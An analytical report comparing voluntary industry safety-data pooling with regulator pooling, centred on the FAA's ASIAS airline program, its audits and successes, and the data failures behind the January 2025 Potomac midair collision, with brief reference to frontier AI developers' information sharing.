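# Industry-run safety information sharing compared with pooling by a regulator

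## What is a safety information pool, and who can run one?

A safety information pool combines safety-relevant facts from several firms so that analysts can compare them and study them together. Firms with risky products build these pools because each firm encounters only some of the ways its kind of product can fail. US airlines have pooled flight records and pilots' reports since 2007. Companies in many industries exchange warnings about cyberattacks. In March 2025, a group of leading AI developers agreed to tell one another about certain dangers in their most advanced models.

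In regulator pooling, a public authority combines information from many firms, usually under legal powers to demand it. Drug regulators do this when they analyse several companies' trials together. Firms can also pool information themselves through a consortium, a body that competitors jointly set up, fund and govern. A regulator can compel a reluctant firm to report and may be able to order a fix. A consortium normally has neither power, but a firm may tell its peers things that it would not volunteer to an official who could fine it. The record on whether this openness makes up for the missing powers differs from one industry to the next.

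### Why pooling helps

The usual argument for pooling is that shared data give more insight into safety than any one organization could gain alone. MITRE (2023), the non-profit corporation that holds the US airlines' pooled data, makes this claim about its own program. MITRE has an interest in the claim, but the rarity of some events supports it, since a single organization may see too few of them to find a pattern that pooled data could reveal.

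Suppose that a product fails in a particular way once in every 10,000 uses, and that engineers need three cases before they notice a pattern. A firm whose customers use the product 5,000 times should expect 0.5 cases. If the failures are rare and independent of one another, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution. Write λ for the expected number. The chance of three or more cases is then one minus the chances of none, one and two:

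P(three or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

For the single firm, λ is 0.5:

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 1 − 0.6065 × 1.625 ≈ 0.014

Ten such firms together have 50,000 uses and expect 5 cases:

1 − e^(−5) × (1 + 5 + 12.5) = 1 − 0.00674 × 18.5 ≈ 0.875

One firm has a 1.4% chance of noticing the flaw, while ten firms that pool their records have an 87.5% chance. Without pooling, the chance that at least one of the ten reaches three cases is only about 13.5%, even though the firms have had exactly the same failures.

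This assumes that the firms' products share the flaw. If the flaw is in only one firm's design, the other nine firms add 45,000 uses but no cases, so the pool is no more likely to reach three cases than that firm would be alone. The assumption holds fairly well for airlines, because they fly the same aircraft types into the same airports. Rival AI models will share some weaknesses more widely than others.

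### From report to remedy

Reaching three cases is only part of the work. Somebody has to collect the reports, often after de-identification, which removes whatever would show which firm or person a report came from. Somebody also has to put them into common terms, because firms describe the same event in different words. Analysts then look for patterns and test them. If a pattern is real, they have to tell the people at risk, and then someone has to get a firm to change a part, a procedure or a model.

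Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), the pool that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry launched in 2007, follows most of this sequence. ASIAS divides its work into collecting, analyzing, monitoring, collaborating and connecting, where "connecting" mostly means outreach to new participants. No stage requires anyone to act. The results go to joint government and industry teams, which develop voluntary remedies.

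Writers on AI have also worried about the later steps. One obstacle that *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists to its own scheme is that recipients of safety information may be unable to protect it, analyse it or respond to it. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, likewise warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them.

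### Five yardsticks

Coverage is the share of relevant firms and events that reaches the pool. In the example above, if only five of the ten firms join, the expected number of cases falls from 5 to 2.5, and the chance of seeing three or more drops from 87.5% to about 46%.

A pool's coverage figure can overstate how much data it holds. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013), a US Department of Transportation audit, put ASIAS's coverage at 95% of operations by the airlines that mainly fly larger aircraft on scheduled routes. But the pool had flight recorder data for only about 41% of those operations, and it had none for some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. A fault that affected one of these types once in 10,000 flights would occur at least ten times a year without appearing in the pool's recorder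 data. Overall coverage later rose, and the FAA estimated that by September 2020 participating airlines accounted for 99% of air carrier operations (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021).

Comparability is how far reports from different firms use the same definitions, so that analysts can count them together. If three firms file the same failure under three different names, a tally shows one case of each and nobody notices that the failure is recurring. The 2013 auditors found that airlines sorted their pilots' reports into inconsistent categories. MITRE was recoding the reports into a common scheme and using automatic classifiers to standardize them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that mandatory schemes can have the same problem if they define an incident vaguely, because each company interprets the definition in its own way.

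Candour is how willing firms and their staff are to report what embarrasses or endangers them. Low candour reduces the number of cases a pool receives, just as low coverage does, and the two effects multiply. If half the firms join and each reports half its cases, the pool can expect 1.25 cases and has a 13% chance of receiving at least three. Without a pool, the chance that at least one of the ten firms would see three cases on its own is about the same.

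Firms have several reasons to hold back safety information. Kolt and colleagues name the loss of commercial secrets, damage to reputation and legal liability. Firms may also free-ride, benefiting from others' reports while contributing little themselves. The FAA has treated publicity as the main threat to sharing. Its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed to shield information the industry volunteers from public disclosure, on the ground that participants would otherwise be reluctant to share it. A legal duty to report can backfire. Kolt and colleagues note that developers who must disclose the results of safety tests may test less rigorously, and so have less to disclose.

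Quality of analysis is how well analysts choose their questions and tell real patterns from chance. Chance patterns multiply as a pool grows. If a pool tracks 1,000 kinds of event, each of which occurs once on average in the period under study, about 80 of them will show three or more cases by luck alone. Analysts therefore need to know how many uses or flights there were in total, and they have to choose what to investigate. The 2021 audit found that the FAA had not yet established a robust process for prioritizing requests for ASIAS analysis.

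The last yardstick is whether anyone who sees a danger in the pool can and does make firms change something. In its 2025 notice, the FAA acknowledged that the industry has wide discretion over whether to adopt remedies from the joint process, because no regulation requires them. In 2013 and again in 2021, the department's auditors found that the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors, who oversee individual airlines, access to the national trends in the confidential data.

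That gap was deliberate. According to the 2013 audit, the FAA held that the confidential data were never meant for surveillance of airlines. The more easily an authority can use a report against the firm that sent it, the less the firm will want to send. A mandatory scheme accepts some loss of candour so that the authority can act on reports, while a voluntary scheme usually gives up some of that ability to act in return for more candid reports.

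### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 12, 2026 treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as three separate activities. People often use the first two terms interchangeably.

The forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in several directions, needs no triggering event, and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated public authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, and the law usually requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, led by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

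The distinction is useful because it keeps a warning network from being mistaken for oversight, but it comes from an industry body whose supporters would have to comply with any reporting duty. The forum recommends that reportable incidents be defined precisely and narrowly, and that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report. There are sensible arguments for both recommendations. Very broad definitions can bury serious reports under trivial ones, and firms will share less if sharing creates legal obligations. Both recommendations would also leave more of the information with the industry.

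A safety information pool most needs reports of near misses and other early signs if it is to find a pattern before anyone is harmed. The forum holds that voluntary channels are generally better suited to such signs when they fall short of a reportable incident. But if they are shared only through those channels, a regulator may learn of an accident without ever seeing the smaller events that led up to it.

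Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, draw the boundary differently. They use "reporting" for disclosure to governments and to other developers, whether voluntary or compulsory. In their scheme, near misses are reported to both groups and to independent experts. Other developers might receive a version without the firm's name, while a government body that could keep the information secure would also get the name. Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reports in one pool. ASIAS lists Mandatory Occurrence Reporting among its datasets, along with the programs through which pilots and airlines report voluntarily. The forum's categories describe how information is passed on, and a single pool can draw on more than one of them.

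### From industry-run to regulator-run

Existing arrangements fall roughly along a line, according to who governs and pays for them and whether firms have any choice about contributing.

The Frontier Model Forum is at the industry end of the spectrum. Its information-sharing agreement is voluntary, and six member companies took part in the first exchanges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum said it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Its position on the spectrum could change, since it is exploring ways to share some information with governments.

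An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body through which organizations in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange information about cyber threats. Members supply much of the information an ISAC circulates, though ISACs' ties to government vary considerably by sector.

Mandatory reporting is at the far end of the range. The law sets which events count, which firms must report them and which authority receives the reports. This becomes regulator pooling only when the authority combines the reports and studies them, and an authority can easily collect thousands of reports without doing so.

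ASIAS falls between an industry-run pool and a regulator-run one, and people who cite it as a success of industry self-organization understate the government's role. The FAA funds the program, requesting $15.0 million for it in *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, and firms pay nothing to join. *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), from the business aviation trade association NBAA, also describes ASIAS as a joint effort of government and industry, funded by the FAA. MITRE is the data steward, a trusted third party that holds members' raw data and releases only agreed results. It also runs research centers for the federal government.

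Industry and the FAA also share control of ASIAS. The US Aviation Safety Team, which grew out of the ASIAS Executive Board, has two chairs, one from industry and one an FAA employee whom the agency's head selects. The team was still active in July 2026, when the helicopter industry's trade association hosted one of its meetings (VAI, 2026). ASIAS resembles a consortium in that airlines choose whether to take part and whether to adopt the remedies. But their regulator pays for the program, helps to govern it, and can write binding rules if it dislikes the result. ASIAS is therefore evidence about partnership between an industry and its regulator, and we can learn little from it about what airlines would have built alone.

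## How does ASIAS pool airline safety data?

ASIAS gets most of its confidential data from two kinds of voluntary program that airlines run for their own use. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other employees report safety problems, including their own violations, without fear of legal or disciplinary reprisal. In a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) program, airlines routinely collect and analyze the digital data that aircraft record in flight. ASAP reports can explain why an aircraft did what its flight data show.

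### From the cockpit to a national finding

One of ASIAS's earliest studies dealt with an increase in reports of incorrect or needless terrain alerts in Northern California. These alerts come from an airliner's terrain awareness and warning system, which warns pilots when they are in danger of flying into the ground. False alarms are a hazard because crews who hear them often may hesitate when a real alarm sounds. Suppose an airliner is descending toward an airport in the region, on the path air traffic control assigned, when a terrain alert sounds. The crew climbs away and lands on a second approach. The captain files an ASAP report, and a mechanic later downloads the flight's recorder data.

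The airline's safety staff see both records first. If the airline has only a few such alerts, they may look like isolated events. The airline removes details that identify the crew and the company, then sends the records to MITRE under a memorandum of understanding. MITRE, not the FAA, signs that memorandum with each member.

In a report to Congress, the FAA (2020) said that in the early years of ASIAS, airlines would take part only if their flight data stayed on servers in their own data centers. Analysts had to work across many separate sites, which made their tools less efficient. As trust grew, the airlines agreed to a central system.

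MITRE then makes the records usable. A captain may mention the location only in the middle of a paragraph, so software has to extract it. MITRE can detect gaps in recorder data but cannot fill them. One airline told the DOT Office of Inspector General that it captured only about 60 to 75 percent of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. MITRE and the FAA could only ask airlines to fix such problems.

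For years analysts studied the written reports and the recordings separately. In 2015 the members agreed to "fusion", which joins the records of a single flight. Analysts start with a continuous radar track from departure to arrival and add the recorder data, the crew's report, any air traffic controller's report, and the weather. Before joining the records, the system removes the aircraft's tail number and encrypts and removes other flight-specific details. Analysts can then see that a terrain alert, a controller's instruction and a captain's complaint belong to the same descent without learning whose flight it was. In 2020 the FAA still described the merging as manual and laborious.

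For most of ASIAS's history, an Executive Board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labor organizations had to authorize each study of the confidential data. No member or agency can order one on its own. The most thorough kind is a directed study, in which a team works with data closer to their raw form than other members see. The board approved few of these. ASIAS analysts had completed seven by January 2013 and ten by August 2015.

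ASIAS became part of the US Aviation Safety Team's process in 2024, and more groups now review a suspected hazard. According to ASIAS, a working group evaluates it first, and a national team then decides whether to enter it in a registry of safety issues and study it further.

ASIAS sends its finished studies on airline flying to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry formed in 1997. CAST began by examining past accidents, working out what might have prevented them, and measuring whether its remedies, which it calls safety enhancements, worked. When CAST receives an ASIAS finding, it decides whether industry or government should act.

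ASIAS analysts finished their study of terrain alerts in 2008, and CAST adopted three enhancements based on it. The analysts also used the findings to look for other places in the country where the alerts were frequent. By then, the captain's report was counted as a single event, without identifying the airline or crew.

### Why airlines hand the data over

Airlines refused to share sensitive data with ASIAS until its rules were settled. Some of those rules limit what anyone may do with the data. In 2015 the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety non-profit, interviewed people who were recruiting business jet operators to ASIAS. Corey Stephens, an FAA analyst, said the agency could not see data specific to one operator or use ASIAS data for enforcement. Jeff Mittelman of MITRE added that members may not use the data for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes.

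The airlines' data are also protected because MITRE holds them. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request records that federal agencies hold, but as Mittelman explained, requests to the FAA do not reach the data at MITRE.

Some information still has to reach the FAA. Its staff attend meetings where airlines describe suspected hazards, and they hear which remedies airlines have adopted. To protect this information, the FAA relies on a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, and the rules that implement it, 14 CFR Part 193, which let it designate a category of volunteered information as protected. The FAA must first issue an order giving its reasons, including that disclosure would discourage people from providing the information and that receiving it helps the agency do its job. After that, the FAA may not release the information under the Freedom of Information Act or other laws except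 as Part 193 and the order allow.

The FAA has extended the protection one category at a time. The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) covered what airlines told the agency about adopting CAST's remedies. The FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected* (2023) expanded the protection of ASAP information that the agency holds.

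The most recent order dates from October 28, 2026. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), it protects safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about the adoption of recommended improvements that participants outside the FAA volunteer through the US Aviation Safety Team. The protection can last indefinitely, but does not cover possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and certain other misconduct. The FAA may still publish de-identified or combined information to explain a change in regulations or to warn the aviation community about a hazard.

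Analysts have good reason to keep a suspected hazard private while they check it, since early reports can be incomplete or wrong. Secrecy about remedies is harder to defend. In its 2025 proposal for the order, the FAA included whether a particular operator has adopted a recommended enhancement in the information to be protected. Adoption is voluntary, and publicly identifying the airlines that declined would be one of the few ways to put pressure on them. The FAA argues that without this protection airlines might not report adoption at all, and the safety teams could not then tell whether a remedy works. That is reasonable, but it leaves passengers unable to check whether an airline has adopted a remedy.

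The protections seem to have reassured members. Stephens said in 2015 that some had left ASIAS after mergers or bankruptcies, but none because of misuse of data. He was recruiting for the program at the time, but the growth in membership is consistent with his account.

### What members get back

Since 2010, ASIAS has provided benchmarks that compare a member's results with a combined, de-identified norm, which members can see on a private web portal. An airline can tell from its own flights whether it is improving, but not how it compares with other airlines. If two in every 1,000 of its landings follow an unstable approach, one in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise off target, it needs other airlines' figures to know whether that rate is high.

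Published averages can reveal an individual airline's data. If only two airlines fly a certain aircraft type, each makes the same number of flights, and their average is three unstable approaches per 1,000 flights, then the airline with a rate of two can work out that its rival's rate is four. A data steward therefore has to guard against disclosure through the averages it publishes as well as through raw records. This is easier with dozens of airlines than with a handful.

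Members can also use the portal to investigate a specific concern. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the business aviation association's safety committee, told the Flight Safety Foundation about using it to assess the risk of running off the end of a runway at Chicago Midway Airport. The data showed which runways there had the problem. Even a business operator that makes 1,000 flights a year, which Charbonneau called a very busy schedule, could not get reliable statistics like these from its own records.

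Charbonneau valued the InfoShare meetings even more. Twice a year, airlines and officials meet privately to describe their safety problems and what they have done about them. About 800 people attended in 2015. ASIAS staff also use what they hear there to decide what to search for in the data. To get the benchmarks, a member has to keep supplying at least one type of relevant data.

### Growth in participation

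Seven airlines signed up for ASIAS in 2007, according to its own history, but the auditors counted 11 members when MITRE took over the system that year. In response to the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, the FAA urged airlines to set up ASAP and FOQA programs. By January 2013, ASIAS had 44 member airlines. The most recent coverage figure, in the last row below, comes from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021).

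| Date | Member airlines | Share of airline operations | Flights with recorder data | Written safety reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 or 11 | not given | a few hundred thousand | not given | ASIAS; DOT Office of Inspector General |
| January 2013 | 44 | 95% | over 9 million | over 136,000 | DOT Office of Inspector General |
| March 2020 | 45 | "vast majority" | over 31 million | 500,000 | FAA |
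| September 2020 | 41 | 99% | not given | not given | Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General |

The columns are not perfectly consistent because the 2013 count of written reports covers only ASAP, while the 2020 count also includes reports from air traffic controllers. Mergers can also reduce the number of member airlines while coverage rises.

Member airlines do not all supply every type of data. At the start of 2013, 39 of the 44 airlines were sending pilots' ASAP reports, but only 24 were sending recorder data, and 12 more were preparing to. ASIAS had much less data from mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew, mostly because many airlines had no reporting programs for them. The FAA could not order airlines to start such programs or to share what they collected.

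Today ASIAS has over 220 member operators. That total includes business jet and helicopter operators, flight schools and other non-airline members, so it isn't comparable to the 2013 figure of 44 airlines. Membership has grown outside the airlines, with the number of business aviation members rising from 15 in August 2015 to 98 by March 2020.

### What the auditors found

Congress ordered the first audit in a 2010 law passed after the Colgan Air crash. Between May 2012 and September 2013, the auditors visited the FAA's program office, MITRE and three airlines (one large, one regional and one cargo). They also surveyed all 893 inspectors and analysts who oversaw airlines from 26 randomly selected FAA field offices, and 475 replied.

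Of those 475 respondents, 292 knew something about ASIAS, and 216 of them said that seeing national trends from ASAP and FOQA would improve their oversight. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported this as 74 percent, but it is 45 percent of all respondents, because more than a third had never heard of ASIAS. Nearly half of those who received the survey did not answer, and they may have been less interested. The survey is good evidence that informed inspectors wanted the trends, but weaker evidence of how much the trends would have improved safety.

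An inspector assigned to one airline mostly sees that airline. National data could help the inspector decide where to look if other carriers have trouble with the same aircraft, or at an airport where the airline is about to start flying. But only about 70 accounts at the FAA gave access to the confidential side of ASIAS, and most belonged to people who worked with CAST or helped run the program. Even the headquarters office that would have written inspection guidance told the auditors that it could not identify emerging national trends because it could not see the data. The FAA had promised to get trends to its inspectors by December 2010, then moved the date to December 2015.

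The FAA's view that the data were not meant for surveillance is a strong objection to letting inspectors read one airline's reports, but a weaker objection to the auditors' recommendation of access to combined, de-identified trends. Even so, an airline might worry that a trend involving its main aircraft type would bring inspectors to its hangars, where they could find and punish violations. To the airline, that would feel much like having its own data used against it.

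Congress asked for a follow-up audit in 2018. When the auditors reported in March 2021, inspectors were receiving some ASIAS information but still weren't receiving the trends. The FAA accepted all three new recommendations and planned to carry them out by June 30, 2022, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

Both audits also looked at the FAA's goal of using ASIAS to identify risks before they led to any incident. The FAA's 2013 plan called for ASIAS to detect unusual trends in recorder data automatically by 2014 and to estimate how likely each dangerous situation was by 2018. In 2021 the FAA did not expect full predictive capability until 2025. ASIAS's timeline lists the start of work on a modernized system under 2025.

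In 2021, auditors found that the FAA lacked a robust process for ranking requests for analysis. This is a serious weakness because ASIAS completed only ten directed studies in about the first eight years, so choosing one hazard meant leaving many others waiting.

### Hazards found and fixed

Besides the terrain alerts, ASIAS reports several other cases in which analysis led to a change. In one, analysts studied departures that deviated from the programmed paths aircraft follow under area navigation, and CAST adopted three enhancements in response. In 2014 CAST adopted its first enhancements based entirely on ASIAS information, with no accident or incident beforehand.

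At Denver the danger was a midair collision between aircraft landing on two parallel runways, 16L and 16R. Collision-avoidance equipment on the arriving aircraft was telling crews to climb or descend away from one another. In 2022 ASIAS analysts supplied evidence to a joint FAA and industry team, and its work led to a new approach to runway 16R, angled 3 degrees away from the straight line. If the angled path meets the straight one at the runway, then five nautical miles out the aircraft is farther to the side by

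5 × tan 3° ≈ 0.26 nautical miles, or about 1,600 feet.

The new approach ended a decade of effort to reduce the risk. A decade is a long time to address a known collision hazard, but the fix did not require each airline to adopt it separately, because changing the approach procedure changes the path for the crews that fly it.

Other findings have led only to warnings, such as a 2018 FAA safety alert that crews at San Francisco might calculate their takeoff using figures for the wrong runway and run off the end. Alerts like this reach operators outside ASIAS, but operators don't have to follow them.

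Some ASIAS work has followed events instead of anticipating them. Analysts examined the Boeing 737 MAX for runaway stabilizer trim in 2019, the year regulators grounded the aircraft after two fatal crashes abroad. In 2023, after the head of the FAA issued a call to action on safety, they studied runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be.

### Has ASIAS lowered accident rates?

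MITRE has promoted ASIAS as a model for work on healthcare, child welfare and tax fraud, saying it has "dramatically improved aviation safety." US airline flying became far safer, but most of the improvement people cite came too early for ASIAS to have caused it.

CAST set out in 1997 to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 percent. According to the program's own timeline, CAST reported an 83 percent reduction in the fall of 2007, when ASIAS began. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the same percentage for the reduction in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS analysts finished their first study in 2008, and CAST first adopted a safety enhancement based on their work in 2009. The 83 percent reduction is therefore evidence for CAST's older method of studying past accidents, and for whatever else made flying safer in that decade, rather than for ASIAS.

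ASIAS may have helped to keep the rate low afterwards, but so may several other changes. Airlines were expanding their ASAP and FOQA programs, and an airline can fix a problem it finds in its own data without a national pool. CAST kept producing enhancements from other evidence. In March 2015 the FAA required airlines to set up safety management systems (formal processes for finding and controlling risks), according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks*. These changes overlapped, and no comparable group of US airlines went without them.

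Fatal accidents are also too rare to show whether a program worked. Suppose a country expects five in a decade and nothing about its safety changes. The Poisson formula used for the pooled product failures gives a chance of about 12.5% that the next decade will have two or fewer, a fall of more than half through luck alone. A single disaster can also make a successful program look like a failure. CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk by 2025, and in January of that year an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington.

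The number of remedies that came from the pool is a more direct measure. The 2013 auditors found that CAST had identified 76 safety enhancements since 2007 and that 5 of them, fewer than 7 percent, resulted from the confidential ASIAS data that airlines had been reluctant to share. This somewhat understates the pool's value, because ASIAS also tracks whether CAST's other remedies are working, and the count stops before the 2014 enhancements and the Denver approach.

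## Why did pooled data not prevent the 2025 Washington collision?

At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, was a member of ASIAS. Evidence of the danger had been building up for years in both ASIAS and the FAA's own systems.

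The jet's approach to runway 33 passed above a helicopter route called Route 4. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude had at most 75 feet of vertical clearance from a landing jet, according to the aviation news report *Task Group* (AIN, 2026). An altimeter could be wrong by that much and still pass the crew's check on the ground. The published altitudes did not keep helicopters clear of airplanes, though some helicopter operators believed they did, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Safety depended on visual separation, in which a pilot sees the other aircraft and stays away from it.

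The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US aviation accidents, listed the FAA's failures first among the causes: placing the route so close to the approach, not regularly reviewing its routes and data, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also cited the helicopter crew's visual separation, the control tower's workload and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter error as causes. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

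### What the records held

Airline pilots had reported close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. A later ASIAS review found 85 such ASAP reports from February 2020 through October 2024, or about 18 a year. Tracking systems had recorded far more encounters. Price (2026) gave the board the count of encounters within 1,000 feet in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The other figures below come from the NTSB's written analysis.

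| Record | What it counts | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Close calls that airline pilots reported | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | Instructions to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
| ARIA | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
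| PDARS | Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 |
| PDARS | Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |

ARIA (Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment) and PDARS (Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System) are FAA systems that use radar and other surveillance data.

The ARIA average matches a total that became well known after the collision. In 2025 the magazine Flying reported more than 15,000 "near misses" at the airport over the same 39 months, and the NTSB's exact count was 15,214. The term "near miss" overstates the danger of most of these encounters, since two aircraft almost a mile apart may be in plain sight of each other. The aircraft came very close in 85 of the 15,214 encounters. This figure comes from tracking data and is unrelated to the 85 pilot reports.

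Pilots' reports can greatly understate a hazard of this kind. A pilot may never notice the other aircraft, or may see it but find nothing worth reporting. Even if every ASAP report had concerned a pass within 500 feet, the reports would have covered only about a quarter of such passes. This comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly and pilots and controllers also used other reporting systems.

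### Gaps in the pool

ASIAS had almost complete coverage of the airlines, but the Army, which operated one of the two aircraft in the collision, did not take part. The Army also did not ask the FAA for data or routinely use the data the FAA published.

Membership alone would have added little, because the Army had almost nothing to contribute. It had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Yet Price told the board that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded the altitude limits at least once. The NTSB judged that the Army would probably have noticed this if its safety staff had analyzed flight data. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half his time on flight safety.

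Helicopter crews also had less to report than airline crews. When a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment triggers an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's pilot may never learn of it. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had triggered such alerts. This single case suggests that some of the risk would have been easy to reduce if the information had reached helicopter operators.

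Counts of close encounters were hard to compare because nobody had a standard definition of "close." The monthly count near the airport was 390, about 66 or fewer than 6, depending on the threshold and the system. ASIAS's early estimates conflicted with later ones, and the NTSB formed a group to sort out the data. Without a common measure, safety staff could not easily tell whether Washington was worse than other cities or whether the problem was growing.

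ARIA produced 874 preliminary risk reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA's reviewers did not classify any of them as a near midair collision. Pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. According to the NTSB, the reviews were subjective and dealt largely with compliance. Checking for compliance misses hazards built into the rules, because two aircraft can pass dangerously close without anyone breaking a rule.

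Poor analysis was also at fault. ASIAS had access to ARIA's proximity data and to collision-avoidance alerts picked up by ground receivers, but its analysts did not actively monitor either. Their work on the Denver approaches suggests they had the skills to do so, but people at Denver already knew of the hazard and could tell them where to look. Near Washington, the analysts would have had to find the hazard themselves.

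PSA could not make up for this. The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports and the collision-avoidance data it received through ASIAS, often several months after the event, but it had no access to the regulator's most revealing records, the proximity data in ARIA and PDARS. PSA was sharing its own data, so this was not the usual concern about pooling, that firms will withhold information from their regulator.

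### The route that stayed in place

Controllers in the airport's tower recognized the danger without a national database. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 accident. Controllers then formed a working group in response, which proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport and repeated the recommendation in later years. Its members told investigators they did not recall higher management ever explaining why the FAA had not adopted it.

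The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots", places where conflicts were likely, on the helicopter chart. Tower staff had used safety reports to identify such places, including the spot where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that the term applied to movements on the airport surface and that the chart's specification did not provide for it. The NTSB found no evidence that the FAA had carried out the documented annual reviews of Washington's helicopter charts that its own rules required.

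Between January 2011 and August 2023, the FAA's confidential program for air traffic staff received 520 reports about the airport, roughly 40 a year, and controllers said they felt comfortable using it. But some other FAA employees feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One safety specialist, who would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final, described several events that staff had not reported, although reporting was mandatory.

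### Did the partnership fail, or the regulator?

The partnership arguably failed. The FAA and the airlines wanted ASIAS to find risks before they caused an accident. It held the pilots' reports and could obtain the tracking data, yet its analysts did not identify the hazard. Because membership was voluntary, the Army could stay out, and the high coverage figure for airlines did not show that a major source of risk was missing. The NTSB concluded that limited access to and use of proximity data had hindered both industry and government.

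The case against the regulator rests on the data already available to the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control. It could consult ASIAS, ARIA, PDARS, controllers' reports and mandatory reports, and it had some access to pilots' ASAP reports. FAA officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that the organization had missed the warning signs. Bryan Bedford, who became head of the FAA after the collision, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the issue "was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it (*FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*).

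Bedford was promoting a reorganization of the agency at the time, so he had an interest in describing the failure as organizational. But outside experts reached a similar conclusion. A committee of the National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, found that the FAA had not consistently used available safety information to identify hazards. According to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* (November 2026), the agency often corrected breaches of procedure without examining the conditions behind them.

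The evidence was less clear before the collision than it looks in hindsight. A manager who saw 390 encounters a month and no collisions could have taken that record as proof that visual separation worked. The record is a weaker excuse for leaving Route 4 in place, because anyone could have worked out the 75-foot clearance from the route's altitude and the approach path, without any statistics.

The evidence against the FAA is stronger. A better ASIAS study could have strengthened the controllers' case, but only the FAA could move the route, and it had already turned down proposals from its own staff. Wider sharing might still have helped, because PSA could have warned its crews about landing on runway 33 and the Army could have corrected its pilots' altitudes. Both could also have pressed the FAA to act.

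The collision is a less direct test of how a regulator handles data about the firms it oversees, because the FAA runs air traffic control itself and the warning signs pointed to problems in its own service. A separate FAA office oversees the Air Traffic Organization, which runs that service, but both answer to the head of the FAA. The FAA requires airlines to notify others who could help address a hazard they find, but its order on handling local air traffic hazards did not require managers to involve anyone outside the agency. A regulator that does not run the service it oversees would have less reason to overlook such signs.

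### The NTSB's remedies

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. One is for the agency to define close encounters objectively and create a public database of them and their locations. Another is that everyone involved in a near collision or a collision-avoidance alert be notified promptly, while the data still exist. The board also asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit data sharing at every air traffic control facility and publish the results.

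The NTSB's (2026) letter to the Army recommends a flight data monitoring program for helicopters and a survey on what keeps pilots from filing safety reports. It also recommends separating flight safety from occupational health, which had taken up most of the safety officers' time.

A public database would avoid one of ASIAS's main constraints. The FAA can count encounters from surveillance data it already collects, so it would not need airlines to volunteer anything. An airline or a journalist could then see a cluster of encounters beneath an approach path and ask the agency about it.

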